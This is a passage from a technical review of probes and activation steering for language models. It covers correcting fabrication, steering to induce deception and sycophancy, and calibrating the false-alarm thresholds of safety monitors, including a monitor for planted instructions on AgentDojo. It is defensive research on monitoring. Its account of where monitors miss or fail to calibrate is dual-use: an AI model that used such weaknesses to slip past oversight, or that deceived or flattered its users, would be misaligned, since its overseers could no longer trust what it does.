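To measure the gap, Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction by subtracting the rows for words such as "Yes" and "The" from the rows for words such as "No" and "cannot". They calculated its cosine with each detecting direction, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine was 0.12 for the cautious-words direction, an angle of about 83°, and −0.06 for the direction built from average activations. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around 0.02.

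Galeone and colleagues considered calculating this cosine first and steering only when it is high, but they rejected the idea for good reasons.

- Many different directions can detect the same thing. The two detecting directions above both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but their cosine with each other was only 0.11. A developer would get a different answer depending on which one went into the calculation.
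- In the JSON case, the cosine between the data-built detector and the working steering direction was also close to chance, even though steering worked every time.
- Llama 3.2-1B has a cosine of 0.20 and refuses every invented entity without help. Gemma 2-2B, at 0.12, usually fabricates.

They propose testing instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The JSON direction does, with an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction reaches only about 0.7 on invented entities. Because there is only one behaviour of each kind, this is a hypothesis for others to test.

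The researchers still regard the small positive cosine as a stable fact about language models, because it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and was the same before and after Gemma's instruction tuning. The choice of words may explain much of this cosine. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", but one adds the row for "It" while the other subtracts it. If the rows for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The researchers used the same word lists in every model, so the overlap could also explain much of the agreement between models.

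### The 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues next turned the cautious-words direction towards the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

where d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detecting one. They tried six angles on 20 invented and 20 real entities, chose 15°, and tested it on 115 harder questions. The "subtle" inventions there had plausible names and details, such as a question about who signed the Treaty of Valmora.

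| Questions | Measure | No steering | Rotated direction, strength 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious inventions (30) | Refused | 40% | 73% |
| Subtle inventions (30) | Refused | 13% | 60% |
| Well-known real things (25) | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure real things (20) | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Real things with odd names (10) | Correct | 60% | 60% |

With steering along the rotated direction, the model refused 18 subtle inventions instead of 4, and wrongly refused one real question. This substantial improvement is good evidence that steering helped on this set. It doesn't show that the rotation helped, because the hard test compares the rotated direction only with no steering.

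The earlier 20-question trial did include the unrotated direction, which produced 17 refusals, compared with 18 for the 15° version and 12 without steering. The researchers acknowledge that a difference of one question is well within chance. On the separate set of 100 inventions, the unrotated direction had already cut fabrication by about 30 percentage points. The rotated direction raised refusals by 40 points on the hard set, but the questions were different, so the extra ten points can't be attributed to the rotation. Running both directions on the same 115 questions would have settled this.

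The fabrication comparison also lacks random directions, though Galeone and colleagues report them for JSON. This matters because a large enough disturbance in any direction might make a small model refuse more.

The intervention strength required differed by model. Gemma 2-2B changed from fabricating to refusing at a strength of 15, and Qwen 2.5-1.5B did so at 5. Llama 3.2-1B changed in the opposite direction, from refusing to fabricating, at −1. The intervention did not change the behaviour of the larger Gemma 2-9B.

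### Steering towards the right answer

Making a model decline a question is easier than making it answer correctly. *Detection Without Correction* tested the harder task on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 500 trivia questions and took the difference between its average activations for right and wrong answers. They added this vector at one layer just before the model began its answer, using three positive and three negative strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned a wrong answer into a right one, which is the 0% success rate mentioned earlier.

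A fixed vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so it could only help where the model already had the answer but didn't give it. Where the model lacked the answer, a failure to correct the output is little evidence about whether the direction influences hallucination. Admissions of ignorance were also counted as failures, even though they would have been an improvement.

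The detectors were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector than the probe, by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC. The probe's advantage is that it can flag a question before the model has written anything.

The result of exactly 0% is also a little suspicious because it held even when the models sampled their answers at random. Resampling usually turns a few wrong answers into right ones by luck. The study doesn't report how many answers changed, what effect random directions had, or whether the same code could steer a behaviour known to respond to steering. Without one of these, it is hard to tell whether the direction has no influence on the answer or the edit had no effect on the model.

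*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) avoids most of these problems. Liu gave Llama-3.1-8B each medical exam question ten times and looked for wrong attempts on questions the model answered correctly at least six times. Liu calls these cases "overthinking". The model can usually answer these questions, so a correction could recover the right answer.

A probe on the finished reply distinguished overthinking from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%, and the probe caught only 34% of the overthinking cases. A second probe, which distinguished overthinking from correct replies, was more accurate, at 81.5%.

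Liu tested 29 versions of fixed linear steering on the full set of 1,273 test questions (slightly fewer for some), varying the vector, layer and strength. None reliably improved accuracy. The table shows some of these versions and a test that removed the overthinking direction instead of adding anything.

| Edit | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
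| Vector matched to the type of error | −0.2 | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| Direction of the stronger probe | +1.5 | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| The same direction at double strength | −3.8 | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Vector shared by all error types | −12.1 | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| Removal of the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 31.3% | 20.7% |

The first row shows almost no net change, but the percentages work out to about 142 wrong answers becoming right and 144 right answers becoming wrong. Some of these would have changed anyway, because the model samples its replies with a little randomness. The net change doesn't show that steering changed hundreds of answers, and a developer who looked only at the corrections would think it worked.

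The controls make this null result more convincing than the trivia one. The same code raised refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline prompts when given a refusal vector, so the edits were affecting the model. Removing the overthinking direction on 300 of the questions lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Removing each of ten random directions on the same questions changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average and never lowered it by more than 2. Steering also failed on Qwen2.5-7B and on a set of science questions.

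### Why the medical corrections failed

Liu's main explanation is that the error signal overlaps with the computation the model needs for the task. The vectors for the three types of error point in similar directions, and 88% of their squared length lies along a shared "right minus wrong" axis. Pushing along that axis disturbs whatever else the model uses it for. Liu notes that the results are equally consistent with another explanation, that correct reasoning depends on the overthinking direction itself.

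Liu also proposes a test to run before steering, which measures how much of a direction lies outside the shared axis. The result was 12% for overthinking, which steering couldn't correct, and 99.9% for refusal, which steering could change. This comparison is weak evidence for the test, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 99.98%, and steering along it would have no effect. Liu presents the measure as a hypothesis based on two cases, and a high score alone is not enough reason to steer.

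A simpler explanation is that the signal appears too late. A probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of 54.4% at the end of the question, before the model started its reply, and 62.3% at the end of the reply (chance is 50%). Most of the signal appears while the model is making the mistake, so a vector derived from finished replies may describe the mistake without being able to prevent it.

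One refinement is to steer only when the probe's score is low. Liu tested this on 300 questions, using a correctness probe to score every token. Steering continuously with the same vector lowered accuracy by 8 points, while four selective versions changed it by −3.0 to +2.7 points, none reliably different from zero. The probe was trained on the last token of complete replies. On tokens in the middle of a reply, it rated the answer as more likely wrong than right 93% of the time, so the selective versions still steered most tokens.

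The only edit that helped used a small trained network to compute a different adjustment for each activation, instead of adding one fixed vector. In a single experiment, it raised accuracy by a modest 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

### Using the signal to abstain

A probe that can't correct answers may still help decide which ones to withhold. When Liu kept only the 60% of test answers that a correctness probe rated highest, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. The probe's AUROC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five simple confidence measures taken from the same run.

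Abstaining withholds about 510 answers, which the 72.3% accuracy doesn't count. The overall accuracy implies that about 300 of them were right. A majority vote over ten attempts reached a similar accuracy, 72.7%, while answering every question, but used ten times the computation. The probe is therefore most useful to a developer who can't run repeated attempts and has a sensible way to handle the questions it rejects.

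### Inducing deception and sycophancy

Most of the evidence so far concerns mistakes, but monitors often look for misconduct. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, and steered the model with the same kinds of direction. They scaled each steering vector so that a strength of 1 moved the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it.

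They measured the effect in two ways. In the first, the model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present, while the researchers steered only the transcript's tokens. If D is the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the effect is

(D_steered − D_without)/(D_with − D_without)

so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now judges the transcript as it judges real examples of the behaviour. In the second, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence.

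The two measures often disagreed. Steering could change how the model classified a conversation without much changing what it wrote. On real conversations labelled for stakes, steering at strength 2 gave an effect of 1.34, more than the full gap, but the judged behaviour in the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, the best probe separated honest from deceptive answers in one new set of scenarios with an AUROC of 0.992, but no direction moved the judged score by more than 1.4 points from its starting value of 2.1.

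Steering succeeded in two cases. On prompts like those in the training data, it raised the judged score for high-stakes behaviour from 4.08 to 7.54. On arithmetic questions the probes had not been trained on, one direction at strength 1 raised the sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.42, but coherence fell to 4.17. At half that strength, coherence was 9.21 but the judged behaviour barely changed. At double the strength, coherence fell to 1, the lowest possible score. A direction that works only in a narrow range, and damages the text even within that range, would be risky to deploy.

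The best detector was rarely the best steering vector. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best on new data, while the plain difference of averages steered best by the first measure. The best layers also differed: the researchers steered layers 6 to 10 for both high stakes and sycophancy, but read layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy. Reusing a monitor's vector at the layer it reads would have missed both the better steering vector and the better layers to steer.

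All of these tests tried to produce a behaviour in a model that wasn't showing it, whereas a safeguard has to suppress a behaviour that is already there. Bajwa and Poesio tried negative strengths, but on examples without the behaviour, where there was nothing to suppress, and they leave suppression to future work. The judged scores average only 24 replies per setting, and nobody had checked the single judge against people, so small differences mean little.

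### How far the negative results reach

These studies are good evidence against assuming that a direction that detects an error will also correct it. They tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the edits added the same vector regardless of the activation. Within those limits, failures occurred in several model families and at many edit strengths and layers.

Fixed linear steering may still improve some answers. Bajwa and Poesio describe work by Li and colleagues (2023), who steered selected attention heads towards truthful answers and found that steering along a difference of averages worked much better than steering along a probe's weights. Liu tested a truthfulness vector on 417 questions and found gains of 0.3 to 3.1 points, none statistically significant. The results may differ because the two studies edited different parts of the network.

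Larger models are mostly untested. The refusal results extend to 70 billion parameters, but refusal was already the easy case, and Gemma 2-9B's resistance suggests that a vector's effect on a small model may not carry over to a bigger one. Edits that depend on the activation and edits trained directly on the outcome are also open questions, and Liu's small network is a reason to explore them.

### How to test a correction

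A developer who still wants to use a probe's direction to correct behaviour should test the edit separately, whatever the probe's AUROC. The developer should first decide whether success means a refusal, a correct answer or an honest admission of doubt. People or a validated judge then have to score the model's output, because the edit will improve the probe's score even if the behaviour doesn't improve.

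The developer chooses the direction, layers and strength on one set of cases, freezes them, and runs several conditions on another set:

| Condition on the same held-out cases | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| No steering | The edit improves the outcome |
| Random directions of equal length, at the same layers and tokens | The improvement depends on this direction |
| The probe's unmodified direction | A rotation or other adjustment adds something |
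| A written instruction in the prompt | Editing activations is better than asking |

The last condition is easy to forget. In the JSON experiment, an instruction not to use code-block markers also worked every time. If every condition gives the same result, testing a vector already known to work, such as one for refusal, can show whether the code is changing the model at all.

The held-out cases must include plenty of ordinary requests, and the developer should count corrected and spoiled answers separately. If c answers improve and d get worse, then (c − d)/√(c + d) measures how far the net gain exceeds chance, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. Liu's small network improved 140 answers and made 104 worse, which gives 2.3. These tests need a lot of data. Even with 1,273 questions, Liu estimates that an individual steering test has about 20% power.

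Damage to ordinary answers matters more than a balanced test suggests. The 15° rotation spoiled the answer to one of 55 real questions (1.8%), though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 10%. If one question in 100 is about something invented, steering all of 10,000 questions at the measured rates would stop about 47 subtle fabrications and spoil about 180 good answers. Steering only after an alarm would spoil about two, if the monitor caught every invention and had a 1% false-alarm rate. Answers to questions that trigger false alarms are probably easier to spoil than average, so the developer should measure the damage on those questions in particular.

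The ordinary requests should also include tasks unrelated to the behaviour and call for both long and short replies. The judge should score coherence separately from behaviour, because in the sycophancy experiment, scoring behaviour alone would have made the setting that damaged the text look best.

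## Setting the threshold and heeding warnings before launch

The estimate that steering after an alarm would spoil only about two good answers in 10,000 assumed a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate. A team sets that rate by choosing a threshold, but it first has to decide whether to measure the rate over harmless messages, tasks or whole agent runs. A monitor that meets its target for one can miss it badly for another.

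### The alarm unit

Suppose a monitor scores every step an agent takes and stops the run as soon as one score crosses the threshold. If each harmless step crosses with probability p, independently of the others, then a harmless run of n steps gets through without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate for runs is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Steps in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
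| False-alarm rate for the run, if p = 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% per step would thus interrupt two in five harmless ten-step runs.

Steps in a real run usually resemble each other, so their alarms tend to cluster. Gao shows that without the independence assumption, if each step has a 5% alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm in a ten-step run can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if all ten steps always raise the alarm together, and 50% if no run ever has more than one alarm. Testing on more steps doesn't narrow this range, because the rate per step doesn't determine how the alarms cluster.

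Mahato and Ren (2026) found a large gap of this kind with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. Within failed episodes, their probe picked out the steps before the failure with an AUROC of 0.972. On clean episodes, the same monitor raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. The AUROC covered only failed episodes, so it didn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt a clean one.

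The usual remedy is to score each run by its highest step score and set the threshold using the scores of harmless runs. This works however the steps depend on each other, provided that runs in deployment behave like the calibration runs. *ReAP* (2026), another study of robot failures, likewise notes that when the threshold varies over a run, calibrating on each run's largest deviation controls false alarms over the whole run, whereas calibrating each moment separately doesn't.

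Calibrating a threshold can work well even with a simple monitor. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues calibrated a threshold on scores from an external model that checks the output. On mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data, their monitor was competitive with more advanced ones based on sequential hypothesis tests.

False alarms become more frequent as runs get longer, as they do with maximum scores on long prompts. If the steps were independent, a threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate on ten-step runs would give a 40.1% rate on 100-step runs.

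The unit should be whatever an alarm makes the operator block or review. If an alarm blocks one reply, the unit is a reply. If a reviewer reads the whole run after an alarm, the unit is a run, and a second alarm in the same run adds little work. For a system that retries its tasks, the unit might be all the attempts at one task, as in Gao's planted-instruction experiment.

Gao later repeated that analysis with one attempt per case. Only four of the ten possible sets of single attempts had enough harmless cases to set a threshold for a 5% budget. All ten had enough for a 10% budget, but the detection rate of the monitor combining text and activations ranged from 0% to 96% across the sets. Small samples probably explain much of that spread.

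### How many alarms will be real

A false-alarm budget also has to reflect how rare the bad cases are. If a share π of cases is bad, and the monitor has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, then Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one case in 10,000 is bad, a million cases will include about 100 bad ones. A monitor that catches 72% of bad cases and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones would then raise 72 true alarms and 49,995 false ones. Only about one alarm in 700 would be real. At 24 reviews per shift, people would need nearly 2,100 shifts to check all 50,067 alarms.

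The same monitor could still be a reasonable first stage in a cascade, since it removes 95% of harmless traffic. If people are to review the alarms directly, the team can calculate the required false-alarm rate from the share of false alarms they will tolerate. The rate would have to be about 0.065% for one alarm in ten to be real, and about 0.007% for half of them to be real.

### From a budget to a threshold

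Gao sets the threshold with a rule based on order statistics (the sorted scores). The team scores m independent harmless units not used in training and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. The r-th highest score becomes the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above it. The team still has to choose r.

The simplest choice is r = 1, which sets the threshold at the highest harmless calibration score. Suppose the budget is 5%, and let q be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless traffic exceeds. The team doesn't know q, but the threshold is too low only if all m calibration scores fall below q. Each does so with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95ᵐ.

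For a budget α, the probability is (1 − α)ᵐ. The team wants this to be at most δ, the risk it accepts of ending up over budget. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A 5% budget then requires at least 59 harmless units, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, just below δ, while 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051. A 10% budget requires at least 29.

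Choosing a different rank doesn't get around this minimum. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that if setting the threshold at the highest harmless score can't guarantee the budget, a lower threshold can't either. According to *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), a team that can't collect more cases can accept either a larger budget or less confidence.

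With more cases, the threshold can come down. The general formula, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, write out for scores in ascending order, becomes in this notation

risk of exceeding the budget ≤ Σ C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r − 1

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of m. The sum is the probability that fewer than r of the m harmless cases fall in the top α of harmless traffic. The team uses the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. With 100 cases and a 5% budget, the sum is 3.7% for the second-highest score (r = 2) and 11.8% for the third-highest (r = 3), so the team sets the threshold at the second-highest score.

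A small calibration set can force a high threshold that misses bad cases a lower one would catch, even when the set is large enough to keep false alarms within budget. With 59 harmless cases, the threshold is the highest score among them. The monitor then flags about 1.7% of harmless traffic on average, although the budget allows 5%. With 372 cases, the team can use the 12th-highest score and flag about 3.2%.

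Many monitors instead use conformal calibration, which needs fewer cases because it promises less.

| False-alarm budget | Harmless cases for 95% confidence | Harmless cases for a conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

A conformal threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within a chosen limit on average over the calibration sets a team might have drawn, but a team has only one set, and its true rate may be above the limit. With 19 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the chance of this can be as high as 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

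Some studies have too few cases for either method. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had five calibration runs on a real robot, which can't support a 10% budget, so it reports no false-alarm rate for that robot.

The last row of the table matters for monitors that act directly on users. The forum post *PSA* recommends reporting detection at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% instead of AUROC. That is good advice, but a team needs about 3,000 independent harmless cases to guarantee the 0.1% rate, and about 41,600 to guarantee 0.007%, the rate at which half the alarms would be real in the base-rate example.

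The cases also have to come from the same distribution as deployment traffic and be independent, so 59 rewrites of one prompt count as closer to one case than to 59. The guarantee covers traffic as a whole, and the rate can be much higher for some users or tasks. To guarantee a 5% limit separately for four kinds of task, a team would need at least 59 harmless cases of each kind.

### Four benchmarks

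Gao applied the order-statistic rule to monitors on four benchmarks. Two use existing datasets, one of high-stakes messages and one for predicting refusals, and the third is the AgentDojo experiment with planted instructions. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses customer-management software in a browser, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail. The table shows the monitors that combine activations with a text baseline.

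| Benchmark | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | Detection (false alarms), 5% budget | Detection (false alarms), 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Before looking at these operating points, Gao set a requirement of at least 80% detection at both budgets, and none of the monitors met it. Gao chose the 80% figure for this project and it is not a general standard, so the reasons the monitors fell short are more useful than the pass/fail result.

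On high-stakes messages, the small calibration set probably accounts for part of the shortfall. With 69 harmless cases, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget had to be the highest harmless score, and the monitor then raised under a seventh of the false alarms allowed on the test set. The lower threshold, meant for a 10% budget, gave only 2.3% false alarms and caught ten percentage points more of the high-stakes messages. It would have met the 5% budget on this test set, but 69 cases were too few to establish that in advance.

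The refusal monitor had plenty of calibration data. At the 5% false-alarm budget, it missed many refusals because they scored no higher than the top few per cent of harmless requests. Gao checked this with the activation-only monitor by dropping the safety margin and setting the threshold at the 5% point of the calibration scores. Detection rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%. At the 10% budget, dropping the margin raised detection to 81.3%, but the false-alarm rate was 11.4%, over the limit.

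On AgentDojo, the monitor with the best ranking score, an AUROC of 0.922, caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget. This monitor averages the activations over the whole request. Such a gap can happen partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold is based on each harmless case's highest score over up to ten attempts. Each harmless case thus has several chances to produce an unusually high score, which pushes the threshold up.

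Gao's two main activation-based monitors for AgentDojo, which read only the last token, had AUROCs of about 0.80, and both exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget on the test set. Each threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, so about 5% of new harmless cases should have exceeded it. The activation-only monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor flagged 15 of 75 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time.

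Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't identify the cause. The calibration and test sets use different user tasks, and each task appears in several cases. The 100 calibration cases may therefore provide much less evidence than 100 independent cases would. The type of task also mattered. At the 5% budget, both false alarms from the text baseline came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, where its false-alarm rate was 14.3% compared with 2.7% overall.

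On ST-WebAgentBench, the independent unit is a task template, because runs built from the same template resemble each other. Only 23 harmless templates were available for calibration, too few for either budget, so Gao set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so a dashboard would show a 0% false-alarm rate. Counting readings instead of templates would have hidden the shortage, because the test set has 2,237 readings but only 28 harmless templates.

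Gao labels two of the tests as having insufficient support because AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases when the plan required 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 harmless test templates when it required 29. The AgentDojo monitor's detection rate is still clearly low, since it detected none of the 38 cases and the 95% confidence interval reaches only about 9%. The other rates are less certain. For example, the activation-only monitor detected 20 of 38 cases at the 10% budget, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 69%.

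The first two analyses are also retrospective, since earlier results on those datasets were already known. The other two tests use a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao didn't choose the benchmarks at random, so the audit can't show how often activation monitors fail. Activations did clearly help on high-stakes messages, where adding them to the text baseline raised detection at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2%.

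### Testing both error rates at once

The order-statistic rule doesn't guarantee any level of detection. On AgentDojo, a threshold satisfied the rule but caught no bad cases. The Learn-then-Test method can guarantee limits on both error rates by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test.

Suppose a team wants at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% detection, and has 80 harmless runs and 100 bad ones. One candidate threshold raises alarms on 6 of the harmless runs and catches 50 of the bad ones. If its true false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of 6 or fewer false alarms would be 0.18%. If its true detection rate were 35%, the chance of catching 50 or more bad runs would be 0.15%. The larger of these, 0.18%, is the threshold's p-value. The team accepts the threshold if the p-value is below a limit that allows for the number of thresholds it tries. If no threshold passes,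 the method selects none.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a monitor, a small recurrent network that reads a robot-control model's activations. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes by the time the robot's failure becomes apparent. The researchers required 90% confidence and repeated training and calibration 14 times in simulation, holding out different tasks or reshuffling the data. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successful runs and 92 to 120 failures.

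| Largest false-alarm rate allowed | Smallest early detection rate allowed | Repetitions with a valid threshold | False alarms and early detection, familiar tasks | False alarms and early detection, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3%, 39.2% | 9.8%, 27.1% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4%, 58.1% | 15.5%, 37.0% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2%, 68.2% | 24.5%, 50.6% |
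| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1%, 84.5% | 59.2%, 77.6% |

For false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, the method abstained on 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions. These abstentions are a useful warning, but they don't measure how often such monitors fail, because the number of abstentions depends on the detection target. For each false-alarm limit, the researchers reported the highest target that at least half of the repetitions could meet, so the method could never abstain on more than seven. A stricter target would have produced more abstentions, and a looser one might have produced fewer.

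The result at 10% depends heavily on sample size. The procedure searches from 40 starting points, and splitting the 10% risk of error among them leaves 0.25% for each. Passing the false-alarm test then requires at least 57 successful runs with no alarms. With 66 successful runs, one alarm would be enough to fail the test, and with 90, two would be. With more calibration data, the same probe might have yielded a threshold.

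On familiar tasks, every threshold that passed calibration met both targets. Podolinsky and colleagues compare this with a conformal method that always returned a threshold but met the false-alarm limit in only 57–71% of repetitions. The comparison is a little unfair to the conformal method, which guarantees the limit only on average, so some misses are expected. It also had to return a threshold in the difficult repetitions, where Learn-then-Test could return none.

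The guarantee did not extend to new tasks. On those tasks, the thresholds that had passed calibration met the false-alarm limit in 40–86% of repetitions, depending on the limit. At the 50% limit, the average false-alarm rate was 59.2%. A threshold that passes calibration therefore still needs a second test on data that resemble deployment.

Podolinsky and colleagues also use the Bayes formula above to convert each pair of targets into a minimum share of alarms that are real, and get 58–71%. These figures are high mainly because more than half of the robot's runs failed. When the false-alarm limit and the detection target are both 15%, they cancel in the formula and leave only the failure rate, 58%. An alarm that carries no information could therefore meet the guarantee for that row, although the monitor did much better in practice.

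A team without labelled failures can still use Learn-then-Test to limit only false alarms. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer. It tests thresholds from the strictest downwards, stops at the first one that fails, and uses the last one that passed. Its monitor reads logs and screenshots instead of activations, but the same calibration would work for a probe.

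Instead of taking the highest step score, their monitor accumulates evidence over the run:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

Here Sₜ measures how unusual step t looks compared with successful runs, and W starts at zero. One odd step has little lasting effect because W falls over the ordinary steps that follow, but a series of odd steps raises W until it triggers an alarm. With a 10% budget, the monitor caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the run ended, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs.

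Kumar and colleagues' comparison of their monitor with a simple token counter gives another reason not to choose a monitor by its AUROC. After a run ended, its total token count predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.802, not significantly worse than the 0.828 for their combined score. During the run, at the same 20% budget, the token counter caught 38% of failures, while their monitor caught 56%.

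### Calibration-time alarms

A calibration-time alarm is a warning, while a team is setting the threshold, that the monitor can't meet its stated error rates. The results above suggest four such alarms. Each calls for a different response, and collecting more data is only sometimes the right one.

| Warning | What triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | Fewer independent harmless units than log δ / log(1 − α) | Collect more, or openly accept a larger budget or less confidence |
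| Unattainable error rates | No threshold passes both the false-alarm test and the detection test | Collect more if the estimates already meet the targets; otherwise change the probe or its role |
| Poor separation at the top | The highest harmless scores are above many of the bad cases | Change the probe |
| Contradictory second sample | More false alarms on a second held-out sample than chance would explain | Refuse launch until the team has found the difference and recalibrated |

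A team can check whether it has too few cases before computing any scores, because the formula requires only a count of the cases. The team can also safely change the budget at this stage, since nobody has seen which choice makes the monitor look better. With 23 harmless templates, Gao could have certified a budget of about 12.2% at 95% confidence, or 10% at 91% confidence. Counting steps or retries as extra cases is the wrong way to make up a shortage.

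If no threshold meets both error-rate requirements, the team should check the estimates to see whether the monitor is too weak or the sample too small. Suppose the team needs 65% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the best threshold gives 75% detection and 3% false alarms on the calibration data, the monitor may well be good enough and the sample too small to prove it. If the monitor detects only 40% at a 5% false-alarm rate, a larger sample will probably confirm that it falls short. The team then needs a better probe or a less demanding role for the monitor, such as passing cases to a second model instead of blocking them.

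Poor separation among the top scores is easy to miss because it barely affects AUROC. The team should read the harmless cases with the highest scores. It can correct any that are mislabelled, provided it checks the labels of low-scoring cases just as carefully. The high-scoring harmless cases will often have something in common, such as being questions about security, and adding similar examples to the training data may help. Cases the team has studied or trained on can no longer be used for calibration, so the retrained probe needs a fresh set. If the team deletes correctly labelled cases because they raise the threshold, the true false-alarm rate will be higher than the stated one.

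For the second sample, the team freezes the threshold and counts alarms on new harmless cases, preferably from a later date or a different source. When the threshold is the highest of m calibration scores, chance is easy to calculate. For k or more of n new cases to exceed it, the k highest scores in the two samples together must all be new ones. With 59 cases in each sample, five or more alarms have a probability of

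(59/118) × (58/117) × (57/116) × (56/115) × (55/114) ≈ 2.9%

Five alarms among 59 would therefore be a reason to stop and investigate. (For other ranks, Gao uses a beta-binomial distribution, which is where the 0.17% for AgentDojo comes from.)

A new threshold set by pooling the two samples is valid only if deployment traffic resembles the pooled mixture, and the contradiction is evidence that the team doesn't yet know what traffic to expect. The team can instead run the monitor silently on live traffic and calibrate on the data it collects, or use thresholds that adapt after launch, though these have their own problems. If the team changes the monitor in response to the second sample, it needs a third sample to test the result.

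The forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* uses a different kind of calibration-time alarm, which fires when removing a probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour as expected. The procedure computes the difference between the average activations of the two classes, then a corrected version that discounts the largest source of variation within each class. If the cosine between these two directions is at least 0.80, the procedure removes the uncorrected direction from every token. Otherwise, it removes the corrected one. The alarm fires if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour includes zero or the behaviour moves the wrong way.

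The post reports that, across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and training stage, the procedure found all 17 directions that affected behaviour and raised the alarm on the other five. The 0.80 cut-off came from the same data, so this isn't an independent test, and the post expresses doubt that the cut-off will carry over to other behaviours. The procedure also removes only one direction, without the refit check described earlier, so an alarm doesn't show that the model ignores the information. An alarm also gives no information about error rates.

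Predicting before launch that a calibrated threshold will stop working is harder, because the team doesn't have the new data yet. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried this on prediction tasks with tabular data from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It used validation data alone to measure how heavily a model's predictions depend on a few of its inputs, and treated heavy dependence as a warning sign. The measure was between 47% and 54% in the three tasks where calibration later failed badly, and between 24% and 49% in the four that held up. Any cut-off low enough to catch all three failures would also have raised one false warning. Seven tasks are too few to settle on a cut-off, and whether an equivalent measure would work for activation probes is untested.

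## Testing whether acting on the alarm helps

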